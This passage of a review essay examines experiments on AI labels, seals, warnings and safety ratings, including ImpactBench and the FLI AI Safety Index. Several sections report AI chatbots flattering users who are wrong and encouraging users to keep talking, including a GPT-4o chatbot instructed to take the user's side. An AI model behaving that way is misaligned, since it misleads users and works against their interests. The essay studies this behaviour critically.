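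The same guess would be a mistake in a market where companies can leave off a bad grade. If buyers responded as these participants did, a company that expected a red label would do better with no label. That incentive is a stronger argument for compulsory labels than the supposed bias. But buyers may not always judge products without labels so generously. In Johnson and colleagues' experiment on connected devices, people preferred a device with a D, the middle grade on that scale, to one without a label.

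An earlier experiment, Pfeuffer (2025), *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, used the same two kinds of product but graded only their data security and privacy. Each of the 102 participants saw both graphic and text labels. With either format, better grades raised trust and reduced anxiety about the product. Text labels produced more trust and less anxiety than graphic ones. However, participants offered to pay more for better grades when the labels were graphic.

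Pfeuffer recommends text labels to increase trust and suggests that graphics might appeal more to companies. But the extra trust in products with text labels was an average across all the grades, and the effects of the grades did not differ systematically between the formats, according to Pfeuffer's later paper. A format that raises trust in poor products as well as good ones doesn't help people tell them apart.

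### Seals with and without an effect

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) tested a seal called the Digital Trust Label. To earn it, a company must pass an independent audit against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. The researchers surveyed 302 people, a sample matching the Swiss population in age and gender. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). They rated both uses from 0 to 100, learned about the seal, then rated both again as if the AI had received it.

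| Use of AI | Rating | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Trust | 49 | 58 | 9.1 |
| High stakes | Willingness to use | 53 | 61 | 8.4 |
| Low stakes | Trust | 67 | 73 | 6.6 |
| Low stakes | Willingness to use | 72 | 76 | 4.6 |

The paper reports effect sizes of 0.27 to 0.51, which match the gains divided by the spread of individual changes. An ordinary Cohen's d, which divides by the spread of people's original ratings, is only 0.18 to 0.30.

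Some of the gain may not be due to the seal. The survey had no control group that rated the same systems twice without learning about a seal. Between the two ratings, respondents were asked whether they would be more likely to accept a decision from an AI with the seal. Anyone who had just answered "yes" had a reason to give a higher rating the second time. The foundation that owns the seal partly funded the survey but had no role in its design or analysis.

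Although 81 percent of people preferred an AI with the seal, only 55 percent thought it addressed their concerns about AI. The researchers also interviewed 12 people, some of whom noted that the seal gave no information about accuracy and could encourage "blind trust". Only 2 of the 12 had correctly understood what "fair user interaction" covered. When asked who should award such a seal, 86 percent of survey respondents named the government or a non-governmental organisation and 5 percent named a company.

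*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that showed a seal to some people and not others, which avoids the problem of repeated ratings. In the first, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company that used AI to evaluate applications. Those who saw a seal rated the system's competence 0.95 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who did not, and their intention to use it 1.1 points higher.

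The second experiment tested the same seal on the same imaginary system with 232 people. The seal raised perceived competence by 2.1 points, more than twice the gain in the first experiment. Both experiments recruited people through social media and personal messages, so the difference may reflect who replied. A more detailed seal, which also listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, raised the rating by another 0.55 points. The list named general principles but gave no evidence of how well the system met them.

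The third experiment, with 846 people in the UK, had a much better sample. Average ratings of competence were 4.3 without the seal and 5.1 with it, and intention to use the system was 3.4 without the seal and 4.0 with it. But the comparison group had read that the system "has not received a certification label". That statement may have lowered their trust, which would make the seal look more effective than it was.

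Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally didn't affect trust in AI systems, but did raise it among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This may help explain the conflicting results, because the issuer in de Almeida and colleagues' third experiment was one that people had reason to respect, a foundation with a panel of experts that used criteria from a European Commission expert group. Wischnewski and colleagues also found that people most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the AI system, but understood these seals least.

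### "Trustworthy" and "reliable"

Some philosophers object to calling AI "trustworthy" because a machine has no goodwill towards its users, and they prefer "reliable". In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) tested whether the choice of word in a label affects people's attitudes to AI that helps with driving.

In one experiment, 478 people read a randomly assigned definition of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI". They then read three stories about AI that helped a driver to plan, park and steer, all using the term they had been assigned, and answered questions about responsibility, confidence and acceptance.

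The word "trustworthy" made no significant difference to 11 of the 13 outcomes, including general trust and intention to use the technology. But people who read the word thought the AI would be easier to use and more benevolent. If each outcome had an independent 5 percent chance of a false positive, at least one false positive would appear about half the time, so these two results need replication.

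If the benevolence result is real, it's a reason to avoid "trustworthy" on safety labels. A component of an AI agent can be well made without caring about anyone, and users who think it means well may watch it less closely. Dorsch and Deroy had no group without a label, so their experiment can't show whether either word is better than no label.

### Labels for developers

Developers also choose between AI models, often for other people to use. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 practitioners, ranging from AI beginners to experts. The practitioners saw labels, based on EU energy labels, for two image-recognition models. The labels showed grades for properties such as accuracy, energy use and robustness, and an overall score that combined them.

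Many interviewees thought the labels would save time, and one compared reading them to shopping for a washing machine. But some interviewees misread them, including people with technical jobs. "Robustness" meant how well a model coped with images altered to fool it, but one interviewee thought it meant the model rarely made things up. Others couldn't tell how the separate measurements affected the overall score.

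The interviewees also disagreed about who should issue the labels. Some wanted an independent central authority, while others preferred companies to label their own models with software that anyone could inspect. Nearly half worried about subjectivity, including that an authority might take bribes or that someone might game the scoring.

Fischer and colleagues found that interviewees talked more about energy use after seeing it on the labels, and suggest that labels can nudge developers towards more sustainable choices. But the interviewers had asked them to discuss the properties shown, so the change may not have lasted beyond the conversation. The interviewees probably also favoured labels, because they had volunteered in response to a public call that mentioned labels, and five had previously worked with at least one of the researchers.

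These labels covered technical performance and efficiency more than safety, but the misunderstandings matter for safety labels too. A developer who misreads "robustness" may choose an unsuitable model for thousands of users.

### Does prior trust decide whether a label works?

Fischer and colleagues describe another possible explanation for the conflicting results on seals, one that Wischnewski and colleagues had used to interpret their own findings. In this theory, labels have the most effect when people already trust a system moderately, and less when trust is very low or very high. A simpler version is that labels raise trust only when it starts below a certain level.

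In the Swiss survey, trust rose by 9.1 points from a starting average of 49 for high-stakes uses, and by 6.6 points from 67 for low-stakes uses. The larger rise from the lower starting point seems to support the simpler version, but it may only reflect where the scale ends, since a rating that starts at 67 has less room to rise. As a share of the available room, trust rose by 18 percent for high-stakes uses and 20 percent for low-stakes uses. The clear rise from 67 is also hard to reconcile with a threshold below 67.

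In de Almeida and colleagues' third experiment, some people judged AI for job or university applications and others judged AI that recommended music or television series. The seal's effect didn't differ detectably between these groups. This is a weak test of the theory, because people's trust in the two kinds of system was similar even without a seal. They rated the competence of the high-stakes application systems only about a third of a point lower than that of the recommendation systems.

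Pfeuffer found that people who generally trusted AI responded more strongly to the labels, rating green products higher and red ones lower, which is the opposite of what a simple threshold would suggest. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI showed the same pattern. Pfeuffer warns that the rating scale may have contributed to these differences, because someone who already gives the lowest rating can't go lower when they see a red label. That explains a weak response to red better than a weak response to green.

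None of these experiments covers the whole range from distrusted to highly trusted systems, so they can't rule out that labels work best for moderately trusted ones. Researchers could test this by randomly attaching the same seal to systems across that range. For now, trust in the issuer is the better-supported explanation, because Wischnewski and colleagues observed its effect within a single study.

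### Why more trust isn't success

These studies generally treat higher trust in a product with a good label as a sign that the label works. But the products were imaginary, so nobody could check whether they deserved that trust.

In the 2026 experiment, Pfeuffer assigned the grades to products at random, to separate how people perceive a product from how trustworthy it is. People still trusted the products with green grades more. Pfeuffer also concludes that labels can help users calibrate their trust, which means matching it to what a product deserves. The experiment can't show this, because none of the products deserved more trust than the others.

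Suppose a certifier awards its seal to 100 AI systems, 30 of them unsafe. Users can't tell which ones are unsafe, and the seal raises their trust in each system by 9 points. A survey would find the same average gain if all 100 were safe. To detect misplaced trust, researchers need systems whose quality they know, including some with the wrong label.

Even when a label is correct, a rise in trust may not change a decision. In the UK experiment, the seal raised the average intention to use a system from 3.4 to 4.0 on a scale where 4 is neutral, so the average participant went from slightly unwilling to undecided. The averages don't show how many individuals changed their minds, if any did.

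Another problem with showing the same person several grades is the demand effect, in which participants work out what the researcher expects and respond accordingly. Pfeuffer's participants read an explanation of the red, yellow and green labels, then saw all of them on similar products and answered the same questions each time. They could easily guess that green products were supposed to get higher ratings. In the payment task, they also had to say how much more they would pay for a better grade, which suggested that they should pay something.

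The products had no prices or detailed features either, so participants had little else to judge them by. AI labels may have much less effect on real decisions, just as food labels had much less effect in Dubois and colleagues' supermarket trial.

Showing each person only one version prevents direct comparison between grades, but participants can still guess the study's purpose if the researchers explain the label at length. Repeated ratings can also make an effect look smaller, because some people want their second answer to match their first. The trust studies are therefore better evidence that people understand whether a grade is good or bad than of how much it would change their behaviour.

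### What people infer from a missing label

A label on one product may change how people see others. In de Almeida and colleagues' third experiment, each participant rated two AI systems. One group saw a seal on one of the systems, while the other group saw no seals. The researchers compared the two groups' ratings of the system that never had a seal.

People who were shown a seal on one system rated the competence of the other, unlabelled system at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the group that saw no seals. Their intention to use the unlabelled system was also 0.3 points lower. The paper is unclear about whether the system with the seal always came first. If it sometimes came second, some people rated the unlabelled system before they had seen a seal, and the effect of seeing a seal first may be larger than these differences.

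This loss of trust may be unfair to a new company that can't yet afford certification, but it would be useful if systems without seals really were less safe. The experiment can't show which is the case. Participants also read that the second system had no certification, whereas on a real listing they would have to notice the missing seal themselves.

People could draw the opposite inference when a label marks something they may want to avoid or treat with caution. Labels for AI-generated content, such as the EU icons in use since August 2026, could lead people to assume that an unlabelled image is a genuine photograph.

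An invented example shows when this assumption would be dangerous. Suppose 40 of 100 images online are AI-generated, and 4 of those 40 are meant to deceive. Honest creators label 30 of the harmless AI images, and nobody labels the deceptive ones. Of the 70 images without a label, 10 are AI-generated, so labelling lowers the chance that an unlabelled image is AI-generated from 40 percent to 14 percent. But all 4 deceptive images are among those 70, so labelling also raises the chance that an unlabelled image is deceptive from 4 percent to almost 6 percent.

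A viewer would be right to think that an unlabelled image was more likely to be a photograph, but wrong to think it was less likely to be deceptive. To detect this mistake, researchers would have to show people unlabelled images, both real and fake, as well as labelled ones, and compare their judgments of the unlabelled images with those of people who had seen no labels at all.

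## Experiments on AI labels that measure choices and judgment

Besides trust ratings, a few experiments have recorded which AI system people used, whether they took its advice, or how much it changed their minds. Most of the labels they tested disclosed accuracy, warned of errors or identified content as AI-generated, so they are similar to safety labels but not actual safety labels.

### A market of good and bad systems

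Erlei and colleagues tested the lemons model with simulated AI systems they had designed, so they knew which ones were bad. They recruited 330 people online, who each made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a skin mark was cancerous, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent. Participants earned £2.50 for taking part, plus 30 coins, worth £0.10, for each right answer. They learned immediately after each decision whether the answer was right, and then ten new systems replaced the old ones.

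The pool contained 3, 6 or 9 bad systems, depending on the group, but the researchers didn't tell participants how many. Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others could also see an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and a third of the bad ones, since a system can do well on a test and still fail on new cases. These six groups had 50 people each. A seventh group of 30 people, with 9 bad systems in the pool, also saw the quality of each system's training data, which revealed the one good system with certainty.

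Erlei and colleagues assumed that people working alone would be right 55 percent of the time, which is worth 16.5 coins per decision. A good system earns 27 coins on average and a bad one 4.5. The table's two columns of average coins follow from these figures, and its last two columns show what participants did.

| Bad systems in the pool | Average coins, random system | Average coins, high-scoring system | Decisions delegated | Extra coins per ten decisions when people saw scores |
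|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 20.3 | 24.2 | 60% | 36.4 |
| 6 of 10 | 13.5 | 19.5 | 48% | 23.8 |
| 9 of 10 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 33% | 8.0 (could be chance) |

The scores helped people choose between systems. People who saw scores had about 60 percent lower odds of delegating to a bad system when six were bad, and about 55 percent lower odds when nine were. Always picking a high-scoring system would have cut the odds by two-thirds, so participants used the scores fairly well. But with nine bad systems, three of the four high-scoring ones were also bad, so even participants who used the scores carefully gained little from them. Erlei and colleagues suggest that the ambiguous scores in this market may also have taken more mental effort to interpret.

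The scores didn't detectably change how often people delegated, so the table combines those who saw them with those who didn't. Someone who saw six low scores could have worked out that about nine systems were bad, because participants knew how often bad systems scored well. With that many bad systems, the average participant would have earned more by delegating nothing. People without scores had to learn from their results but barely did. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many.

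The group with full information almost always avoided the bad systems, but delegated only 57.7 percent of its decisions. Making the rest themselves cost these participants an average of 147 coins (about £0.49) compared with delegating everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish for control and lingering distrust as reasons, but didn't test them. People hired to judge skin marks and hotel reviews may also have felt they ought to judge some themselves. With only 30 people and a few pence at stake per decision, this result is weak evidence that users would turn down a much better system when the choice mattered.

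Conditions in the market also favored the labels more than those in a directory of agent skills would. The accuracy score detected bad systems with a sensitivity of 67 percent and a specificity of 100 percent, so a low score was never a false alarm. Participants had passed a quiz on what the information meant, and they got feedback within seconds. A bad system cost them a few pence, whereas a malicious skill can do serious damage without its user noticing. The experiment was less favorable to the labels in one respect, because participants had to move the cursor over a system to see its score.

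### A certificate for a robo-advisor

People might attend more closely to a label when more money is at stake, but researchers can rarely afford large stakes. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) used hypothetical money instead. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an online bank's adviser should invest. One group's adviser was an AI system with no quality label. For a second group, the well-known German testing organisation TÜV had certified the AI. A third group read that the AI was "formally verified", meaning that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would respect clients' risk preferences and goals. The fourth group had a certified human adviser.

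The labels had no statistically significant effect on how much people invested, although the paper's subtitle raises the question of whether verification is irrelevant for trust "yet decisive for investment behavior". The average investment was about €56,000 with the verified AI, €54,500 with the certified one and €51,700 with the one without a label. If the labels had no effect, chance would produce differences this large more than half the time (p = 0.54). The medians were further apart, at €65,000 with the verified AI and €50,000 with each of the other two. A second test, which doesn't assume bell-shaped data, also found nothing significant.

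The median exaggerates the difference because people favoured round numbers. When many answers are €50,000 or €80,000, a few people changing their minds can move the median a long way. The average investments for the verified and unlabelled AI differed by €4,300, a Cohen's d of about 0.14. Because investments varied so widely, the effect of verification could plausibly be anywhere from a decrease of roughly €3,000 to an increase of roughly €12,000. The experiment doesn't show that verification affects investment, but it can't rule out an effect large enough to matter to a bank.

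Stated trust didn't differ significantly either, averaging between 3.0 and 3.2 out of 5 for all three AI advisers. The labels may have had little effect because each came with a caveat. The caveat for the TÜV certificate, for example, was that certification did not ensure that the AI functioned correctly.

Participants did feel they understood the verified AI better than the unlabelled one (3.3 against 2.95 out of 5). News of results had a far larger effect. At the end, participants read that the adviser had either gained 10 percent a year or lost 3 percent a year, partly because of the market, and trust differed between the two groups by d = 1.25. A mathematical proof is much better evidence of an adviser's reliability than one run of good or bad luck, but participants responded to the luck. Users who judge an agent skill only by whether it did the job could make a similar mistake.

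### Warnings about a flattering chatbot

The experiments above tested whether information helps people choose an adviser. Warnings can also be used to protect people while they are taking advice. Chatbots tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning helps people resist it.

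Legislators were already considering such warnings. Ibrahim and colleagues cite California's Senate Bill 243, on companion chatbots, and New York's Senate Bill S9051B, which targets features of AI companions considered unsafe for minors. They write that recent proposals on the social use of AI have focused on simply telling users that they are talking to a machine.

The experiment included 2,610 people who had been in a real dispute, such as one over excluding somebody or meddling in another person's business. Each discussed the dispute with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers instructed the chatbot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. A quarter of participants saw no label. The others saw one of three banners that stayed above the conversation. The basic banner said that the chatbot was AI, not human. The second warned that it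 might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third added that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

The basic banner had no detectable effect on any outcome. The two explicit warnings slightly lowered trust in the chatbot's morals (d = 0.18 and 0.16) and in its performance (d = 0.11 for both). People who saw these warnings also thought the chatbot was less objective and were less inclined to use it again.

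After the conversation, participants rated how much they felt they had been in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table shows the effect of each banner compared with no label, with the plausible range in brackets. If a warning helped people resist flattery, the figure for being in the right should be negative and the figure for making amends positive.

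| Banner | Belief in being right (d) | Willingness to make amends (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot is AI | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Chatbot may flatter | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Chatbot may flatter, and flattery does harm | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

None of these effects is statistically significant, but that alone doesn't show that the warnings failed. Before collecting data, Ibrahim and colleagues chose d = 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter. They would conclude that a banner had no meaningful benefit only if the whole plausible range for its effect was below 0.15 in the helpful direction. An effect of 0.15 is small enough that a random person who saw the warning would be more willing to make amends than a random person who didn't about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the warning had no effect.

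By that rule, the results clearly exclude a meaningful benefit in only two of the six cases, the effects of the basic banner and the strongest warning on making amends. The basic banner's effect on people's belief that they were right falls on the boundary, and the other three ranges extend past it. The experiment rules out effects much above 0.2, so these warnings can't be a strong defence against flattery, but the explicit warnings may still slightly reduce people's belief that they were right.

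The contrast in the paper's title is therefore less sharp than it sounds. The explicit warnings changed belief in being right by 0.08 and 0.09, almost as much as they changed trust in the chatbot's performance (0.11). Only one of these two results was statistically significant, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance. There is better evidence of a gap between trust and making amends, because the strongest warning had almost no effect on making amends.

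Nobody in the experiment talked to a neutral chatbot, so the results can't show how much the flattery influenced participants without a warning. If flattery had raised their belief that they were right by d = 0.3, for example, a warning that lowered it by 0.09 would have removed nearly a third of that effect. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier experiments that did include a neutral chatbot, in which flattery made people less willing to repair a conflict. Some participants may also have been right, and a warning that made them less confident would not have helped them.

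Ibrahim and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the weak effects. First, flattery may work by making people feel understood, while a warning changes only their considered opinion of the chatbot. Participants felt just as understood and cared for with the warnings as without them, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Second, people may accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them. Third, a warning may make users feel they know how the system works, which makes them more comfortable relying on it. The proof in the robo-advisor experiment also gave people a stronger sense of understanding, but this didn't increase their trust in the advisor.

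A warning about a particular reply might work better than a general warning if users think the general one doesn't apply to them. For *Safety Nudges* (2026), Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues built a browser extension that uses a second AI model to check each chatbot reply for problems such as flattery, overconfidence and invented facts. A small mark appears under the reply, and users can click it to see an explanation and the suspect passage. Forty-five frequent chatbot users tried the extension during two weeks of ordinary use. Nearly all reported becoming more aware of AI's possible harms, but the researchers found no clear change in how the group behaved. One participant reported putting less emotion into prompts after noticing how often the replies were flattering. A study of 45 people could easily miss a modest effect, and the marks were passive, so users could ignore them.

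### "Can make mistakes" and wrong answers

The most familiar warning on chatbots is that they can make mistakes. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested it on 186 medical students in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. The students chose between two diagnoses in each of three cases, then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct. They changed their diagnosis 15.9 percent of the time when the explanation came with a prominent warning and 15.3 percent of the time when it did not.

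This is weaker evidence against the warning than the paper's title suggests. The researchers wrote the cases to fit both diagnoses, so a student who changed their mind wasn't necessarily making an error. The students also gave the AI's advice only about half the weight that people usually give to advice in such experiments, so there was little overreliance for the warning to correct. The estimate is also imprecise. If the rate without the warning is about 15 percent, the true rate with it could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 32 percent.

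Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used questions with right answers and found some benefit. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. After answering alone, they saw advice from GPT-4o, selected by the researchers so that half was good and half was bad, and answered again. They received $1.28 for taking part and up to $0.26 more for correct answers. For one group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to the problem. For another, the researchers highlighted words the model had generated with low confidence, and for a third they removed the final answer, so participants had to work it out from the reasoning.

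A warning that makes people ignore all advice would reduce reliance on wrong answers, but at the cost of the right ones. Bo and colleagues therefore measured

appropriate reliance = share of good advice followed / share of bad advice followed

Suppose people follow 60 percent of good advice and 40 percent of bad advice, a ratio of 1.5. If a warning cuts these to 45 and 30 percent, they make fewer errors from following the AI, but the ratio is still 1.5 and they are no better at telling good advice from bad. If the warning instead cuts only the share of bad advice they follow, to 30 percent, the ratio rises to 2.

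On the logic questions, the reminder was the only one of the three designs that significantly improved this ratio. The other two made people more likely to reject wrong advice, but also seemed to make them reject more correct advice. None of the designs improved the ratio for the jars. The reminder's success also needs replication, because with three designs and two tasks, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time, and no design made participants' final answers to the logic questions significantly more accurate. Each person saw the reminder only a few times, and Bo and colleagues doubt that its effect would last.

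Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed this kind of experiment and concluded that general warnings about AI errors had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures studied. Information about where a system tends to fail looked more promising. In one experiment they describe, by Cabrera and colleagues (2023), people who read such information were better at catching the AI's errors in three kinds of task. Citing sources also helped, probably because it made answers easier to check. Explanations without sources made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

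A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to check. A specific warning can save them effort. For example, telling users that an AI agent often deletes the wrong files when two folders have similar names is more useful than telling them it "may make mistakes", provided someone has tested the agent well enough to know this.

### Labels that say AI made something

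A growing number of laws, including the EU's AI Act, require labels on AI-generated content, and members of both houses of the US Congress proposed similar rules in 2023. These labels show where content came from, not whether it is safe or true, but one argument for them is that they will make people more critical.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether labelling a message as AI-generated changes how persuasive it is. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans rated their support for a policy, such as paying college athletes, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of the policy and rated their support again. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about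 who wrote it.

The messages moved people's views by 9.7 points on average. Compared with no label, the AI label increased this shift by only 0.1 points, with a plausible range from a decrease of 1.7 to an increase of 2.0, so it reduced the messages' effect by about a sixth at most. Of the people who saw the AI label, 95 percent believed it, so inattention doesn't explain the result.

The label called the AI an expert, which may have offset any suspicion, so a plain "AI-generated" label might work differently. The researchers had also corrected factual errors in the messages, so readers had less reason to resist them than they would propaganda. The experiment can't show whether a label would help people reject a false message.

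Earlier findings were mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI instead of a human. This result may be compatible with that of Gallegos and colleagues, who measured changes in participants' views, because people can call an argument unpersuasive and still be persuaded by it.

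Labels on images may fail earlier, because people don't take them in. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 UK adults the same article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site written by academics. The article had either a real photograph or a closely matched AI image, with or without a line stating the image's source. Participants could then ask for the site's weekly newsletter. Later, they said whether they thought the image was AI-generated.

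| Image | Asked for the newsletter | Thought the image was AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 36.5% | 47.2% |
| Real photograph, credited | 39.3% | 42.9% |
| AI image, no label | 37.0% | 45.8% |
| AI image, labelled | 37.2% | 51.6% |

Neither the AI image nor the label significantly changed demand for the newsletter, and the sample was large enough to rule out effects larger than about 5.5 to 8 percentage points. But the label hardly changed whether people believed the image was real. Nearly half of those who saw a caption saying AI had made the image still said it was real, although participants spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average.

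People who thought the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when the photograph was real. Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs drive behaviour, but they randomised the images and labels, not the beliefs. Readers who already distrusted the site may have been quicker to suspect its pictures. The question about the image also came after the newsletter offer, so some people may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

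The label raised the share of people who thought the AI image was artificial by only 6 points. Even if that belief lowers demand by 10 points, the label would have lowered demand by about 0.6 points (0.06 × 10), which is too little for the experiment to detect. A more noticeable label might have a larger effect, but that would not necessarily benefit readers, since the article was equally accurate with either picture.

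### Choosing between real models

No published experiment appears to have asked people to choose among real AI models that carry safety ratings. Participants in Erlei and colleagues' study chose among simulated systems. Elangovan and colleagues put warnings on real chatbots' replies but didn't ask anyone to compare the chatbots.

The missing experiment would need a trade-off between safety and other qualities, because a safer AI model may cost more, work more slowly or refuse more requests. The simulated market had no such trade-off, so the system with the better record was the better choice. Researchers could offer several models for a paid task, show safety ratings to a random half of participants and record which model each person used. One model should have a better rating than it deserves, so that the researchers could see whether people checked its output less.

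Experiments on AI labels would also have to measure what happens after users make a choice, because a model's test performance can be a poor guide to what its users achieve. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial by Bean and colleagues (2026) in which 1,298 members of the public tried to identify what was wrong in medical scenarios. Some used one of three older models, while a control group relied on its usual sources. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9 percent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than the control group. A label reporting the models' own scores would have been accurate but of very little use for predicting how well these users would do.

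## Safety ratings of AI models and what they rest on

Several organisations already rate AI models or the companies behind them, so an experiment on how people choose between models wouldn't have to invent its labels. By December 2026, the public could look up ratings of how models treat their users, how companies manage risk and how suitable AI products are for children. Singapore had also planned a label for AI apps, but it became a voluntary fact sheet.

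### The AI Nutrition Label

In October 2026, researchers from the MIT Media Lab, the University of Southern California, UC Berkeley and the Psychology of Technology Institute launched ImpactBench, which tests whether AI models help or harm the people who use them. It summarises each model on a one-page AI Nutrition Label.

MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* defines 809 behaviours, 460 of them good, such as supporting the user's own reasoning, and 349 bad, such as flattery. For each behaviour, an AI model wrote three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version of the user. That made six conversations per behaviour, or 48,540 across the ten models tested. A second AI model played the user and pressured the tested model to behave badly. A third read the conversation and decided whether the behaviour had occurred. A model passes if it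 shows a good behaviour or doesn't show a bad one, and the label turns its results into a grade for each category of behaviour.

The label grades benefits and harms separately. The models showed good behaviours in 69 percent of tests but avoided bad ones in only 53 percent. *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that the models' scores differed by up to about 16 percentage points on good behaviours and nearly 39 points on avoiding bad ones. Someone choosing a model can therefore learn more from the harm grades.

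In emotional conversations, the models only avoided encouraging the user to keep talking 1.7 percent of the time. If almost every model fails, a failing grade shows developers what to fix but doesn't help parents choose a model, just as an A didn't help customers in San Diego choose a restaurant.

Human experts agreed with the AI judge's verdict in 80.5 percent of assessments and disagreed in 6.9 percent. In a separate check, the majority view of an outside panel matched the judge's verdict 83.3 percent of the time, but the panel's members often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored between 0.12 and 0.54 depending on the behaviour, so a different panel might have reached a different majority on the most contested behaviours.

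MIT Media Lab warns that its results come from stress tests, so they don't show how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use or how it affects users. The lab rates Google's Gemini, among other models, and lists Google.org, Google's charitable arm, as a supporter.

### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies instead of models. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, from test results to protection for whistleblowers. Most of the evidence was public, and five companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades.

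Anthropic scored highest with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0), followed by OpenAI with a C (2.28) and Google DeepMind with a C (2.01). Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F.

Letter grades exaggerate some differences and hide others. OpenAI was 0.02 points short of a C+, and might have got one if a single expert had graded it a full letter higher in one area. xAI's F (0.65) was closer to Z.ai's D− (0.88) than to Mistral's F (0.33). The overall grade also hides differences between areas. Meta beat Z.ai overall, but in Current Harms, which includes safety test results, Meta got a D− and Z.ai a C−. A user who cares mostly about how a chatbot behaves today might reasonably prefer the company with the worse overall grade.

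Some of the 37 headings also reflect the institute's own views, so someone who disagrees with those views would want a different grade. Companies get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable.

### Risk ratings for children

Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group for children and families, has rated AI products since November 2023. Its researchers use each product as a teenager would, where possible through a teenager's account with the protections turned on, according to *How we conduct AI risk assessments*. This tests the whole product, including its default settings, whereas ImpactBench tests only the model.

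The researchers rate a product against eight principles, such as keeping children safe and using data responsibly, then give it an overall risk level: minimal, low, moderate, high or unacceptable. They set the overall level by weighing the likelihood and consequences of each harm they find, not by averaging, so a chatbot's usefulness for homework doesn't offset the risk if it encourages self-harm. A harm with "considerable" consequences that happens occasionally counts as a moderate risk, but a severe harm is unacceptable even if it is infrequent.

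Under this rule, a strong area can't offset a failing one, as it can in the company grades. But the rule still depends on judgment, because researchers have to decide what counts as severe or infrequent. A product can also meet the standard and still fail some children. The standard currently requires a chatbot to recognise at least 95 percent of clear statements that a user is in crisis, so one that just met this minimum would miss 50 of every 1,000.

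Some of the companies whose products Common Sense Media rates help fund the ratings. Common Sense Media says that it keeps full editorial control, and that companies see the findings before publication but can't approve them. It has called the Grok chatbot unsafe for teenagers and major chatbots unsafe for supporting teenagers' mental health, which suggests that funding the ratings doesn't get a company a better one.

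### Singapore's fact sheet

Singapore announced in July 2024 that it would issue guidelines similar to consumer product labels (Damazo-Santos, 2024, *Singapore to introduce transparency, testing guidelines for generative AI*). In May 2026, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, was still describing them as "nutrition labels" that would show right and wrong ways to use an AI product. She said the scheme might be voluntary at first while the government learned how effective the labels were (Malay Mail, 2026).

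The result, published on 20 July, was IMDA's *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*. IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, asks companies that offer chatbots to the public to write a "chatbot info card". The card should explain what the chatbot can be used for, how reliable and safe it is, what happens to users' data and how to report problems, with at least one specific statement on each. IMDA also asks companies to show a short safety statement and a link to the card when someone first uses the chatbot.

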